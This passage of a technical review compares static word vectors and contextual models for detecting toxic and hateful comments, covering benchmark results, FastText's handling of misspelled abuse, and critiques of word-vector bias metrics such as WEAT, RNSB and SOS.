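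A second test uses data from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a competition that ran on the data science site Kaggle from December 2017 into 2018. Jigsaw released 223,549 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, with labels for toxic, severe toxic, obscene, insult, threat and identity hate. A comment can have several labels. About 10 per cent have at least one, and only 689 are labelled as threats. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) trained five neural networks on this data and on 24,783 tweets. Each network used either Stanford's Twitter GloVe vectors or FastText vectors that the researchers had trained on 95 million Wikipedia talk comments. If vectors work better on the kind of text they were trained on, the FastText vectors should work better on the Wikipedia comments and the GloVe vectors on the tweets.

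| Network | Wikipedia, GloVe | Wikipedia, FastText | Tweets, GloVe | Tweets, FastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.748 | 0.776 | 0.769 | 0.775 |
| LSTM | 0.777 | 0.752 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| BiLSTM | 0.777 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.775 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 0.772 | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.773 |
| Bidirectional GRU with attention | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.791 |

The results did not match the prediction. On both datasets, GloVe gave better results with the same three networks and FastText with the other two, so the better set of vectors depended on the network and not on the source of the comments. The differences were small, and on Wikipedia the AUCs never differed by more than 0.002. A logistic regression on short character sequences, without word vectors, reached an F1 of 0.776 on Wikipedia, about as good as most of the networks.

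Changing the word vectors can alter which comments a classifier flags while leaving its overall F1 score nearly the same. Van Aken and colleagues compared the outputs of the two CNNs on the Wikipedia comments and found an average correlation of 0.91, but only 0.82 for threats. On threats, the FastText version had an F1 of 0.73 and the GloVe version 0.67. A developer who checks only overall F1 would miss these differences.

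### A record that did not hold up

In *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*, Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017) trained three networks on 16,000 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. They compared starting from Twitter GloVe with starting from random vectors, the baseline that Elsafoury and colleagues left out, and fine-tuned the vectors in both cases. GloVe raised F1 from 0.814 to 0.839 with a CNN, from 0.804 to 0.808 with an LSTM, and from 0.825 to 0.829 with the FastText classifier. The standard deviations were between 0.01 and 0.025, so only the CNN's gain is large enough to take seriously.

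The paper became known for a different result. Badjatiya and colleagues averaged a trained network's word vectors for each tweet and fed the averages to gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The best version used the LSTM with random starting vectors and reached an F1 of 0.930. With GloVe starting vectors instead, the F1 was 0.848. Taken at face value, these scores meant pretrained vectors made an abuse classifier considerably worse.

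The explanation was a mistake in the evaluation. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined the published code and found that the first stage had learned its vectors from the whole dataset, including the tweets later used for testing, so the vectors already contained information about the test labels. When they learned the vectors from the training tweets alone, macro F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for each class) fell from 93.1 to 73.1 per cent. They corrected the record-setting system but not its GloVe counterpart, so these figures don't show which starting point was better.

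They also found that two users had written 65 per cent of the hateful tweets, and that a single user had written more than 90 per cent of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning what those people tend to write about. When Arango and colleagues made sure that no user appeared in both the training and test data, macro F1 dropped to 43.9 per cent. It was 47.5 per cent when they trained on the whole collection and tested on the tweets that Elsafoury and colleagues call HateEval.

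Elsafoury and colleagues took their Twitter-Racism and Twitter-Sexism datasets from this collection and split it at random. Their scores on these two datasets therefore partly measure how well each set of vectors helps a classifier recognise a few prolific users. That might be why Twitter-Racism is the exception when Twitter vectors are compared with Wikipedia vectors.

### Static vectors against contextual models

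Changing from static vectors to a contextual model usually makes a bigger difference than changing from one static set to another. Malik, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection*, used the same type of classifier, an MLP, with three ways of representing a tweet. One was TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words found in few documents. The others were Twitter GloVe and BERT. Macro F1 on their three collections of tweets was:

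| Representation | Davidson | Founta | Twitter Sentiment Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| GloVe Twitter | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Malik and colleagues write that pretrained representations generally beat TF-IDF with an MLP. Their results support this for BERT but not for GloVe, which did worse than plain word counts on all three collections, possibly because they trained the neural networks with a very low learning rate (step size). Such a rate is normal for fine-tuning BERT but may have left the GloVe networks undertrained.

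In a more recent comparison, Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026) used the same type of classifier throughout. For *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, they used each of six models to turn every comment into a single vector, then trained CatBoost, another system of boosted decision trees, on the vectors. One of the six, potion, is a newer model similar to GloVe that averages fixed vectors for words and word fragments. The other five are contextual. The table shows AUC.

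| Model | Parameters | English | Russian | Lithuanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| potion (static) | 128 million | 0.777 | 0.934 | 0.830 |
| gemma | 308 million | 0.848 | 0.961 | 0.826 |
| bge | 569 million | 0.828 | 0.970 | 0.874 |
| snow | 568 million | 0.842 | 0.971 | 0.874 |
| jina | 572 million | 0.837 | 0.972 | 0.887 |
| e5 | 560 million | 0.855 | 0.978 | 0.876 |

The most useful comparison is between potion and bge, because potion's makers derived its static vectors from bge. Potion's AUC is about 0.05 lower in English and about 0.04 lower in the other two languages. Vector length doesn't explain potion's deficit. Potion has 256 numbers per comment and e5 has 1,024, but when Vaičiukynas and colleagues compressed both to 64, potion's English AUC was 0.770 and e5's was 0.859. Word order may explain part of the deficit. Averaging the static vectors discards word order, and the classifier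 here has no BiLSTM to take it into account.

In *CoGate-LSTM* (Mohammad, 2025), a BiLSTM with attention and static GloVe vectors outperformed fine-tuned BERT on 159,571 comments from the Jigsaw challenge, with a macro F1 of 0.858 against 0.812. The gap was wider on rare labels such as threats (0.64 against 0.51). BERT was probably undertrained. It had at most three passes through the data, while the BiLSTM was allowed up to 60 and used a training method designed for rare labels. Boosted trees on TF-IDF features also beat BERT, with a macro F1 of 0.835, which also suggests that the BERT baseline was weak. Still, the result shows that a well-trained model with static vectors can be competitive on this data, where much of the abuse is explicit.

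Context should matter more when the hostile words are missing. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) studied hate expressed through hints, sarcasm or coded language. It fine-tuned embedding models with 560 million to 7 billion parameters, most of them built on large language models. Their macro F1 exceeded that of the best earlier systems by at most 1.10 percentage points when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but by up to 20.35 points when the datasets differed. The paper didn't test static vectors such as GloVe, but they would probably have scored lower than the earlier systems, which were already contextual.

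Contextual models don't always transfer better to other datasets. In Malik and colleagues' tests, a CNN trained on the Founta tweets and tested on the Davidson tweets had a macro F1 of 0.55 with GloVe and 0.80 with ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT. When the datasets were swapped, GloVe scored 0.54 and ELECTRA 0.49, both poor results.

For explicit abuse, classifiers that use word counts are nearly as accurate as much larger models. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) compared a variant of TF-IDF, which weights word counts, with fine-tuned transformers (the family of networks that includes BERT) and language models. On posts from Gab and Reddit, accuracy was 0.889 with word counts, 0.910 with RoBERTa and 0.919 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. On a merged dataset, the accuracies were 0.821, 0.872 and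 0.879. RoBERTa accounted for most of the improvement over word counts, and the far larger gpt-oss-20b added less than 0.01 on either dataset.

### What the accuracy costs

The main argument for static vectors is now their speed. Mohammad's GloVe BiLSTM took 12 milliseconds per comment on an ordinary processor and 2.8 on a graphics processor, while BERT took 520 and 45. Mohammad lists the GloVe model at 15 megabytes and BERT at 418, but the GloVe figure seems to leave out the table of vectors. At four bytes per number, the full 840B set takes up about 2.6 gigabytes, although a developer can discard the words that a service doesn't need.

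Some published comparisons exaggerate how much computation static vectors save. *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media* (2025), which classifies posts about mental health, lists 1.1 million arithmetic operations for a GloVe BiLSTM and 179 billion for BERT, a ratio of about 160,000. But the GloVe figure is about twice the network's 510,000 parameters, which is roughly the number of operations needed to process a single word, while the BERT figure must cover a long text. For texts of the same length, the ratio is probably in the hundreds. Static vectors may not make training faster, since in Malik and colleagues' experiments a GloVe BiLSTM took longer per pass through the data than the smallest transformers.

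Small contextual models also cost much less than commercial language models. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) compared classifiers built on embeddings, a fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and several GPT models. DistilBERT classified messages best and cost less than 1/260 as much per message as comparable commercial language models. The GPT models were tested on only 100 messages and the others on 654, so the accuracy ranking is less certain than the difference in cost.

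## Misspelled abuse and vectors built from word fragments

People who post abuse often misspell it, sometimes by accident and sometimes to get past a filter. A classifier with no vector for the misspelling may miss the one word that makes a comment abusive. FastText can always build a vector for the misspelled word from its fragments, and its *FAQ* specifically mentions misspelled and joined words. The vector's usefulness depends on how much of the original spelling remains.

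### How FastText builds a vector

Bojanowski and colleagues first add a mark to each end of a word, so that "idiot" becomes `<idiot>`. The marks distinguish the word "her" from the letters "her" inside "where". The algorithm then takes every sequence of three to six characters, marks included. "Idiot" has 14 sequences, with five of length 3 (`<id`, `idi`, `dio`, `iot` and `ot>`), four of length 4, three of length 5 and two of length 6. A word of $n$ letters has $4n-6$ sequences.

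With $z_g$ for the vector of sequence $g$, the vector of a word $w$ is

$$u_w=\sum_{g\in G_w} z_g$$

Here $G_w$ contains all the sequences in the word, plus the whole word if it is in the vocabulary. "Idiot" therefore has 15 component vectors, and every training step on the word adjusts all of them. Training on words such as "radio" and "studio" also adjusts the vector for `dio`, so that vector blends unrelated meanings. Few other words contain `idiot>`, so its vector is much more specific.

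There are about 309 million possible six-letter sequences alone, too many to store a vector for each. FastText uses a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each sequence one of 2 million numbers, and sequences with the same number share a vector.

FastText builds a vector for an unseen word by adding up the vectors of its character sequences, since the word has no vector of its own. Explosion, the company behind the text-processing library spaCy, describes this as an average rather than a sum, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. For the public English sets, Mikolov and colleagues give a different formula, which adds the word's own vector to the average of its sequence vectors. This gives the word's own vector much more weight, so the vector for a misspelling that lacks one may be less similar to the vector for the correctly spelled word.

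### Which misspellings it should handle

The table shows how many of the sequences in "idiot" also occur in four other strings. The last column applies to fastText's vectors for 157 languages, which use only sequences of length 5.

| String | Shared sequences, lengths 3 to 6 (out of 14) | Shared sequences, length 5 only (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| youidiot | 10 | 2 |
| idiooot | 7 | 1 |
| idiom | 6 | 1 |
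| idoit | 1 | 0 |

As a rough guide, if all the component vectors had the same length and unrelated directions, the cosine between "idiot" and "idiooot" would be $7/\sqrt{15\times 22}\approx 0.39$. The cosine between "idiot" and the typo "idoit" would be $1/\sqrt{15\times 14}\approx 0.07$, about what two random vectors might give.

FastText should therefore handle repeated letters, extra endings and joined words fairly well, because they leave long stretches of the original intact. It should do badly when a typo changes the middle of a short word, and many common insults are short. Replacing one letter affects at most 18 sequences. A 13-letter word has 46 sequences, so at least 28 survive, but replacing the middle letter of "idiot" leaves only 2 of 14.

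Words can share character sequences without sharing a meaning. "Idiooot" has seven sequences in common with "idiot", but six of them also occur in "idiom". It also loses sequences that distinguish the insult from "idiom", such as `diot>`. Its vector could easily end up closer to "idiom" or "idiosyncratic" than to "idiot".

Real vectors give similarly mixed results. In fastText's tutorial *Word representations*, the nearest neighbour of "enviroment" is another misspelling, "enviromental", with a similarity of 0.91, while the correct "environment" comes eighth, at 0.70. Explosion tested floret, its compact version of fastText, on "univercities". The two nearest words were "universities" and "institutions", but the next were "generalities" and "individualities", which resemble "univercities" mainly in their endings.

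Tests on correctly spelled words can fail to show the drawback of using only character sequences of length 5. Bojanowski and colleagues compared similarity scores for rare English words with human ratings and got a correlation of 0.48 both with length 5 alone and with lengths 3 to 6. A developer who looked only at this test would see no reason to keep the shorter sequences, but they are often the only ones a misspelled short word shares with its correct spelling.

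### The wrong file

Only the binary version of a FastText set (".bin") includes the sequence vectors needed to build vectors for unseen words. Subword training influences the vectors in the plain table (".vec"), but a developer who downloads only that table can't use it to build a vector for a missing misspelling, just as with GloVe.

This is easy to miss from the names of the downloads. fastText describes one of its English sets as trained with subword information, but the download is a ".vec" file, which can't build vectors for new words. NeuML repackages that file as its *FastText StaticVectors model*, which has the same limit. By contrast, Fast Sentence Embeddings' *fasttext-crawl-subwords-300* includes a separate 2.4-gigabyte file of sequence vectors, which is the space that 2 million vectors of 300 four-byte numbers would need.

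Developers settle for the plain word table partly because it is smaller. Explosion says that spaCy usually imports only the word table from FastText, because adding the sequence table would push a typical installation above 2 gigabytes. Floret stores words and sequences together in fewer than 200,000 rows, which reduces the vectors from about 3 gigabytes to under 300 megabytes.

Published studies of abuse detection are often unclear about which file they used:

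- Elsafoury and colleagues list FastText sets with and without subwords, but their paper doesn't say whether they loaded plain tables or full models.
- Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained their own FastText vectors on tweets, and van Aken and colleagues trained theirs on Wikipedia comments. Both teams could have built vectors for unseen words.
- *Towards non-toxic landscapes* reports that FastText's subword set covered every word in its comments, which suggests a full model.

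A result labelled "FastText" may involve no subwords if the paper used FastText's own text classifier. FastText's *List of options* gives the classifier's default minimum and maximum character sequence lengths as zero, which means it ignores character sequences by default.

Even the full public fastText models may not show how well subword vectors can work. According to fastText's tutorial, subwords work better with skip-gram than with CBOW, but the public English sets and the 157-language sets all use CBOW.

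### The same corpus with and without subwords

Elsafoury and colleagues directly compared sets of FastText vectors trained on the same corpora with and without subwords. The table gives the BiLSTM's F1 scores.

| Corpus | Subwords | HateEval | Twitter-Hate | Twitter-Racism | Twitter-Sexism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | no | 0.675 | 0.843 | 0.741 | 0.654 |
| Common Crawl | yes | 0.660 | 0.830 | 0.746 | 0.657 |
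| Wikipedia and news | no | 0.650 | 0.827 | 0.706 | 0.653 |
| Wikipedia and news | yes | 0.650 | 0.820 | 0.736 | 0.633 |

Subwords made no consistent difference with the BiLSTM. With the simpler MLP, for each corpus, they left F1 unchanged on one dataset and lowered it on the other three, by as much as 0.061.

If the study loaded plain tables, these figures measure only how subword training changed the vectors of known words. A small loss would not be surprising, since in Bojanowski and colleagues' tests, subwords lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.72 to 0.71 for common English words, though they raised it from 0.43 to 0.47 for rare ones.

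If the study loaded full models, building vectors for unseen words didn't help on these tweets. That would be plausible for English, because when Bojanowski and colleagues built vectors for the unseen words in the English rare-word test instead of leaving them blank, the correlation rose only from 0.46 to 0.47. On one German test it rose from 0.64 to 0.70, probably because German forms many long compounds.

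### Why ordinary test sets are a weak test

Few comments in an ordinary test set depend on a misspelled word for their classification. If 5 per cent of the roughly 420 hateful tweets in the Twitter-Hate test set did, that would be 21 tweets. If subword vectors helped a classifier catch ten that it would otherwise miss, F1 would rise by about 0.015, no more than several of the unexplained differences in the table.

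The way researchers collect abuse probably makes such comments even rarer in their data. The searches that produced the Twitter-Racism and Twitter-Sexism data used terms in their usual spelling, so they were unlikely to find a tweet whose only hostile word was misspelled.

Large vocabularies already contain many misspellings. The nearest neighbours of "hello" in fastText's English crawl vectors include "hellooo", "heyyyy" and "Hiiiii". The search covers only words in the vocabulary, so each of these spellings has its own entry. Common misspellings of insults probably have entries too, in which case a plain table can handle them without subwords.

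A better experiment would take comments that a classifier gets right, misspell the abusive words, and run the same classifier with the plain table and then with the full model. The difference in recall would show how much the constructed vectors help. The experiment would also need misspelled harmless comments, to check whether the constructed vectors cause false positives.

### Building vectors from characters for abuse detection

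Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2018), in *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection*, addressed unseen words. About 32 per cent of the distinct tokens in their 16,202 tweets were missing from an English spelling dictionary, compared with 14 per cent in their Wikipedia comments. Some of the missing tokens were misspellings, and others were words that people had run together, often in hashtags.

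Mishra and colleagues' baselines used GloVe vectors, fine-tuned on the labelled text, and gave every unseen word in the test data the same vector. One baseline was a GRU, and the other added up the vectors in a comment and passed the sum to boosted decision trees. Mishra and colleagues first added counts of short character sequences as features. They then trained an LSTM to read a word letter by letter and predict its fine-tuned vector, and used it to produce vectors for the unseen words. The vectors FastText constructs for unseen words can't reflect fine-tuning in this way, which is the mismatch Madhyastha and colleagues found in parsing.

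The table gives macro F1 in per cent.

| Input | Tweets, GRU | Tweets, summed vectors | Wikipedia toxicity, GRU | Wikipedia toxicity, summed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 78.01 | 75.93 | 88.65 | 85.49 |
| Word vectors and character counts | 79.19 | 79.31 | 89.29 | 87.12 |
| The same, with vectors for unseen words | 79.37 | 79.80 | 89.31 | 87.02 |
| Characters only | 72.36 | 71.94 | not reported | not reported |

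Most of the improvement came from the character counts. Vectors for unseen words added 0.2 to 0.5 points on tweets and almost nothing on Wikipedia, where the language is cleaner and the training data covers more of the important words. Characters were useful when added to pretrained word vectors, but classifiers that used characters alone did four to six points worse than those with the vectors.

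These scores don't isolate misspelled abuse. Mishra and colleagues show individual tweets with altered spellings that only the full system caught, but they don't report recall on such tweets as a group. The tweets also come from the collection that Arango and colleagues criticised for its few prolific users, and character counts may pick up those users' spelling habits. (On the same tweets, Mishra and colleagues found that GloVe starting vectors beat random ones, the reverse of Badjatiya and colleagues' flawed result.)

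### Learning from misspellings

FastText learns about spelling only indirectly, through the sequences that words share. Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, added a second training task that moves a misspelled word's vector towards that of the correct word. The combined loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{FT}+\alpha\frac{|T|}{|M|}L_{SC}$$

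$L_{FT}$ is FastText's usual loss on a corpus of $|T|$ words, and $L_{SC}$ is the loss on $|M|$ pairs of misspelled and correct words. $\alpha$ sets the weight of the spelling task. The corpus was 4.3 billion words of Wikipedia. A program generated the 20 million pairs by imitating typing errors that people had corrected in their own search queries.

On word similarity, ordinary FastText worked well for small spelling changes, and the new vectors did better when more of the word had changed. Edizel and colleagues then tested both kinds of vectors in a system that labels each word's part of speech. When trained on clean text, the system with FastText vectors had an F1 of 94.3 on clean text but only 30.5 when every word was misspelled. The new vectors alone did not fix this, and with $\alpha$ at 0.05, F1 on the misspelled text was 28.5.

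Misspelling 10 per cent of the training words helped far more, raising FastText's F1 on fully misspelled text from 30.5 to 65.7 while barely changing its score on clean text. With the new vectors, the F1 on misspelled text was 68.9 instead of 65.7. These scores are for part-of-speech tagging, not abuse detection, and a text with every word misspelled is an extreme case. But the result suggests that a developer worried about misspelled abuse should add misspelled examples to the training data before looking for better vectors.

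### Spelling correction, character features and subword tokenisers

Correcting spelling before looking up the vectors works with any vector set and should suit accidental typos. Mishra and colleagues argue that it is poorly suited to deliberate misspellings, because people may change a word too much for a corrector to recover it or run several words together. They didn't test a corrector. They also point out that one shortened spelling can stand for "cannot" in one sentence and a sexist slur in another, and a corrector that looks at words in isolation would correct both the same way. When they tried using the surrounding characters, the GRU's macro F1 barely changed, going from 79.37 to 79.21 on tweets and from 89.31 to 89.35 on Wikipedia toxicity.

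Character features have performed better. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), a survey, describes a character-based classifier for Yahoo comments that raised AUC from 91 to 92 per cent and beat several recurrent networks. It also covers a network for tweets that used both words and characters and reached a weighted F1 of 82.7 per cent, against 81.4 for a logistic regression on character sequences alone. These scores, like those of van Aken and colleagues' character-based logistic regression, come from ordinary test sets. They are evidence that characters help detect abuse in general, but they don't measure how many misspelled insults a classifier catches.

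Contextual models such as BERT use a subword tokeniser, which splits an unfamiliar word into pieces from a fixed list. Every spelling therefore gets some representation, but the pieces don't overlap as FastText's sequences do, so a small typo can replace all of them. The model can partly compensate by using the rest of the sentence, though this may not help much if the misspelled word is the only sign of hostility. Edizel and colleagues left the robustness of contextual models to future work.

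Features that catch more misspelled abuse could also increase false positives on identity terms. Mishra and colleagues argue against spelling correction partly because it ignores how strongly some character sequences indicate abuse. Their examples are "musl" and "wom", the opening letters of "Muslim" and "women". A classifier that learns to treat these sequences as signs of abuse will also raise the scores of harmless comments about Muslims and women, which is the label route at the character level. Mishra and colleagues report no error rates for comments that mention these groups, so the size of the effect in their classifiers is unknown.

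## What the vectors themselves associate with identity groups

The vector route requires pretrained vectors in which identity terms resemble hostile words. Researchers can check for this without training a toxicity classifier by computing a vector bias score, which measures group associations from the vectors alone. (The literature calls it an intrinsic bias metric.)

### WEAT: comparing two groups of words

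The best-known vector bias score is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). It imitates a psychological experiment that measures how quickly people pair, for example, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. For a word $w$, a list of pleasant words $A$ and a list of unpleasant words $B$, the association is

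$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

WEAT then compares two lists of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as first names common in two ethnic groups. The effect size is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose two names in $X$ have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and two in $Y$ have 0.02 and −0.02. The means differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation of all four numbers is 0.045, so $d$ is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If every association were a tenth as large, $d$ would be the same. WEAT therefore measures how cleanly two groups separate, and a high score can come from a difference too small to matter to a classifier.

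The p-value is the share of random regroupings of the target words that produce a larger difference than the real grouping. Four names can be split evenly between two target lists in only six ways, so very short lists can't provide much evidence.

The same three researchers give detailed results in a draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016). In the 840B GloVe set, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. The effect size for flowers compared with insects was 1.50. Google's word2vec vectors also gave large, significant effects in every test.

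A large effect can come from writing that isn't hostile. The unpleasant words include "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which can appear near a group's names because of the group's circumstances or news about it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also found that the gender association of 50 job titles correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. Vectors mix facts about a group with attitudes towards it. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

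Many WEAT results on gender concern stereotypes that are not hostile. The effect size for associating women's names with family and men's with careers was 1.81, but a link between "Lisa" and "wedding" seems unlikely to make a classifier flag a comment. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the pleasantness test with longer lists of emotion words. It confirmed the difference between European American and African American names but found no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names.

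### RNSB: a sentiment classifier applied to identity terms

WEAT compares only two groups at a time. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, proposed a score for any number of groups, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB). Like ConceptNet's tutorial, it trains a logistic regression on the vectors of positive and negative words. It then applies the classifier to $t$ identity terms, such as nationalities, and gets a probability $f_i$ that each term is negative. Dividing each probability by their total gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the score measures how far these shares are from equal:

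$$\text{RNSB}=\sum_{i=1}^{t}p_i\ln(t\,p_i)$$

For three terms with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, RNSB is 0.20. It is also 0.20 for probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, although the classifier would then classify all three terms as positive. Because RNSB measures inequality between groups, it would be zero, a perfect score, if all three probabilities were 0.9 and every group was therefore classified as negative.

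| Identity terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Sweeney and Najafian tested nationalities and found much more bias in GloVe than in word2vec. ConceptNet's tutorial used nearly the same method on first names from four ethnic groups and found slightly more bias in word2vec. Which embeddings appear more biased may therefore depend on whether the test uses names or nationalities.

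RNSB also doesn't show the direction of bias. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that it can't distinguish vectors biased against a group from vectors that debiasing has pushed too far the other way. Their two-group version subtracts one group's average probability from the other's and divides by the sum of the two, so the sign shows which group the vectors associate more with negative sentiment.

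### SOS: similarity to swear words

Negative words are only a rough substitute for abusive ones. "Cancer" is unpleasant, but a toxicity classifier mostly learns from insults. The systematic offensive stereotyping (SOS) score of Elsafoury and colleagues is closer to what matters for toxicity, because it compares identity terms with swear words. They started from a list of 403 offensive expressions, kept the 279 that were single words, and averaged their vectors. For each identity term $i$, they computed the cosine $c_i$ between the term's vector and this average. They then rescaled the cosines within each vector set so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1:

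$$\text{SOS}_i=\frac{c_i-c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}$$

A group's score is the mean over its terms. The terms for women, for instance, are "woman", "female", "girl", "wife", "sister", "mother" and "daughter".

| Vector set | Women | Men | LGBTQ | Straight | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 0.293 | 0.209 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.390 |
| GloVe 6B (Wikipedia, newswire) | 0.435 | 0.347 | 0.669 | 0.500 | 0.234 | 0.169 |
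| GloVe 42B (Common Crawl) | 0.567 | 0.462 | 0.480 | 0.195 | 0.446 | 0.291 |
| GloVe 840B (Common Crawl) | 0.318 | 0.192 | 0.472 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.278 |
| GloVe Twitter | 0.679 | 0.447 | 0.454 | no terms | 0.464 | 0.398 |
| Urban Dictionary | 0.509 | 0.436 | 0.582 | 0.361 | 0.282 | 0.244 |
| 4chan and 8chan | 0.880 | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.414 | 0.326 | 0.176 |
| FastText crawl | 0.284 | 0.215 | 0.503 | 0.542 | 0.494 | 0.311 |
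| FastText crawl, subwords | 0.473 | 0.422 | 0.445 | 0.277 | 0.531 | 0.379 |
| FastText wiki-news | 0.528 | 0.483 | 0.555 | 0.762 | 0.393 | 0.265 |
| FastText wiki-news, subwords | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.579 |

In 14 of the 15 sets that Elsafoury and colleagues tested, marginalised groups (women, LGBTQ people and non-white ethnic groups) had a higher average than the other groups. The exception was FastText wiki-news with subwords, where the averages were almost equal (0.632 and 0.635). With a different list of 427 swear words, marginalised groups scored significantly higher in 11 sets, so the general pattern seems fairly robust.

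The differences between sets are more striking. The score for women is 0.880 in the 4chan and 8chan vectors, 0.679 in Twitter GloVe and 0.293 in word2vec, which was trained on news. This order is roughly what one would expect from the sources. LGBTQ terms have their highest score, 0.669, in the GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire. Elsafoury and colleagues find this notable because they expected Wikipedia to contain the least profanity.

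### What the rescaling hides

These comparisons between sets are weaker than they look because rescaling gives every set a term with a score of 0 and a term with a score of 1, whatever the original cosines were. Cosines from 0.02 to 0.05 in one set and from 0.20 to 0.60 in another would both rescale to the range from 0 to 1, although the second set links identity terms to swearing far more strongly.

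A term's score can also change when another term's cosine changes. Suppose three terms have cosines of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, so the middle one scores 0.5. If the lowest cosine fell to −0.30, the middle term's score would rise to 0.83 even though its own similarity to swear words stayed the same.

In the wiki-news pair, the version with subwords scores higher for all six groups, and the score for white ethnic groups more than doubles. Some of that could come from a single term that moved away from the swear words. In the crawl pair, subwords raised the score for women from 0.284 to 0.473 but raised the score for men by slightly more. The score for LGBTQ terms fell in the crawl pair and rose in the wiki-news pair. These differences do not establish that subword vectors associate any group more strongly with abuse.

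Rescaling also complicates a finding about debiasing. One method for removing gender bias lowered the score for women in GloVe 6B from 0.435 to 0.266, while the score for non-white ethnic groups rose from 0.234 to 0.354. Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that reducing one bias may unintentionally increase another. They may be right, but if debiasing moved the highest-scoring term, the ethnic terms' scores could have risen without any change in their vectors.

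Comparisons within a set are safer because every term goes through the same rescaling. The gap between women and men is 0.232 in Twitter GloVe, 0.181 in the 4chan and 8chan vectors and 0.084 in word2vec. By this measure, the message boards no longer stand out, because their words for men also score high. (The size of a gap still depends on each set's range, so even this ranking is uncertain.)

### Hostility, subject matter and missing words

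Words for straight people score higher than LGBTQ terms in four of the ten sets in the table that have a score for both. Many swear words refer to sex, so any word about sexuality may resemble them. Hostility towards straight people is an unlikely reason. The high LGBTQ score in the Wikipedia vectors could also come from this resemblance to swear words, or from articles that discuss slurs and discrimination.

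Missing words may also have distorted the scores for straight people. The list contains only "heterosexual" and "cisgender", and the average is exactly 0.500 in both word2vec and GloVe 6B. The simplest explanation is that "heterosexual" scored 1, the highest of any identity term, and "cisgender" was missing and counted as 0. Elsafoury and colleagues list a score of 0 for Twitter GloVe, which has neither word. If they treated other lists the same way, missing terms would lower those averages too. The LGBTQ list includes "lqbtq", apparently a misprint, and the list of non-white ethnic groups includes "middle eastern", which can't have an entry in a set that covers only single words. The scores for women are probably unaffected, since all seven words are common.

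Even a real association between an identity term and insults can have several sources. People may write abuse about a group, members of the group may reclaim a slur, or journalists may quote an attack to condemn it. All three kinds of text can bring the term's vector closer to those of insults, and the source makes little difference to how the vectors affect a classifier.

### How much depends on the word lists

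In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 well-known papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work. Some lists contained stereotypes. For example, a list of words for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled".

To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained vectors on two collections of book reviews, one of romances and one of history and biography. In each collection, they measured how similar the vectors for words about women were to those for unpleasant words, using six published lists of words for women. The lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results for the history and biography reviews varied so much that a researcher could reach different conclusions about which genre portrays women more negatively, depending on the list. Results from Google's pretrained vectors varied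 similarly.

*From co-creation to technical bias detection methods* applied WEAT to Icelandic FastText vectors and got very different results from two versions of a test linking national origin to success. One version had an effect size of −0.13 (p = 0.60), and the other had an effect size of 1.04 (p = 0.0085). The same project found no significant bias in four tests on sexual orientation and gender identity. However, the p-values of those tests (0.83, 0.84, 0.50 and 0.67) are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each target list had only two words. Tests with so few words provide very little evidence about whether the vectors are biased.

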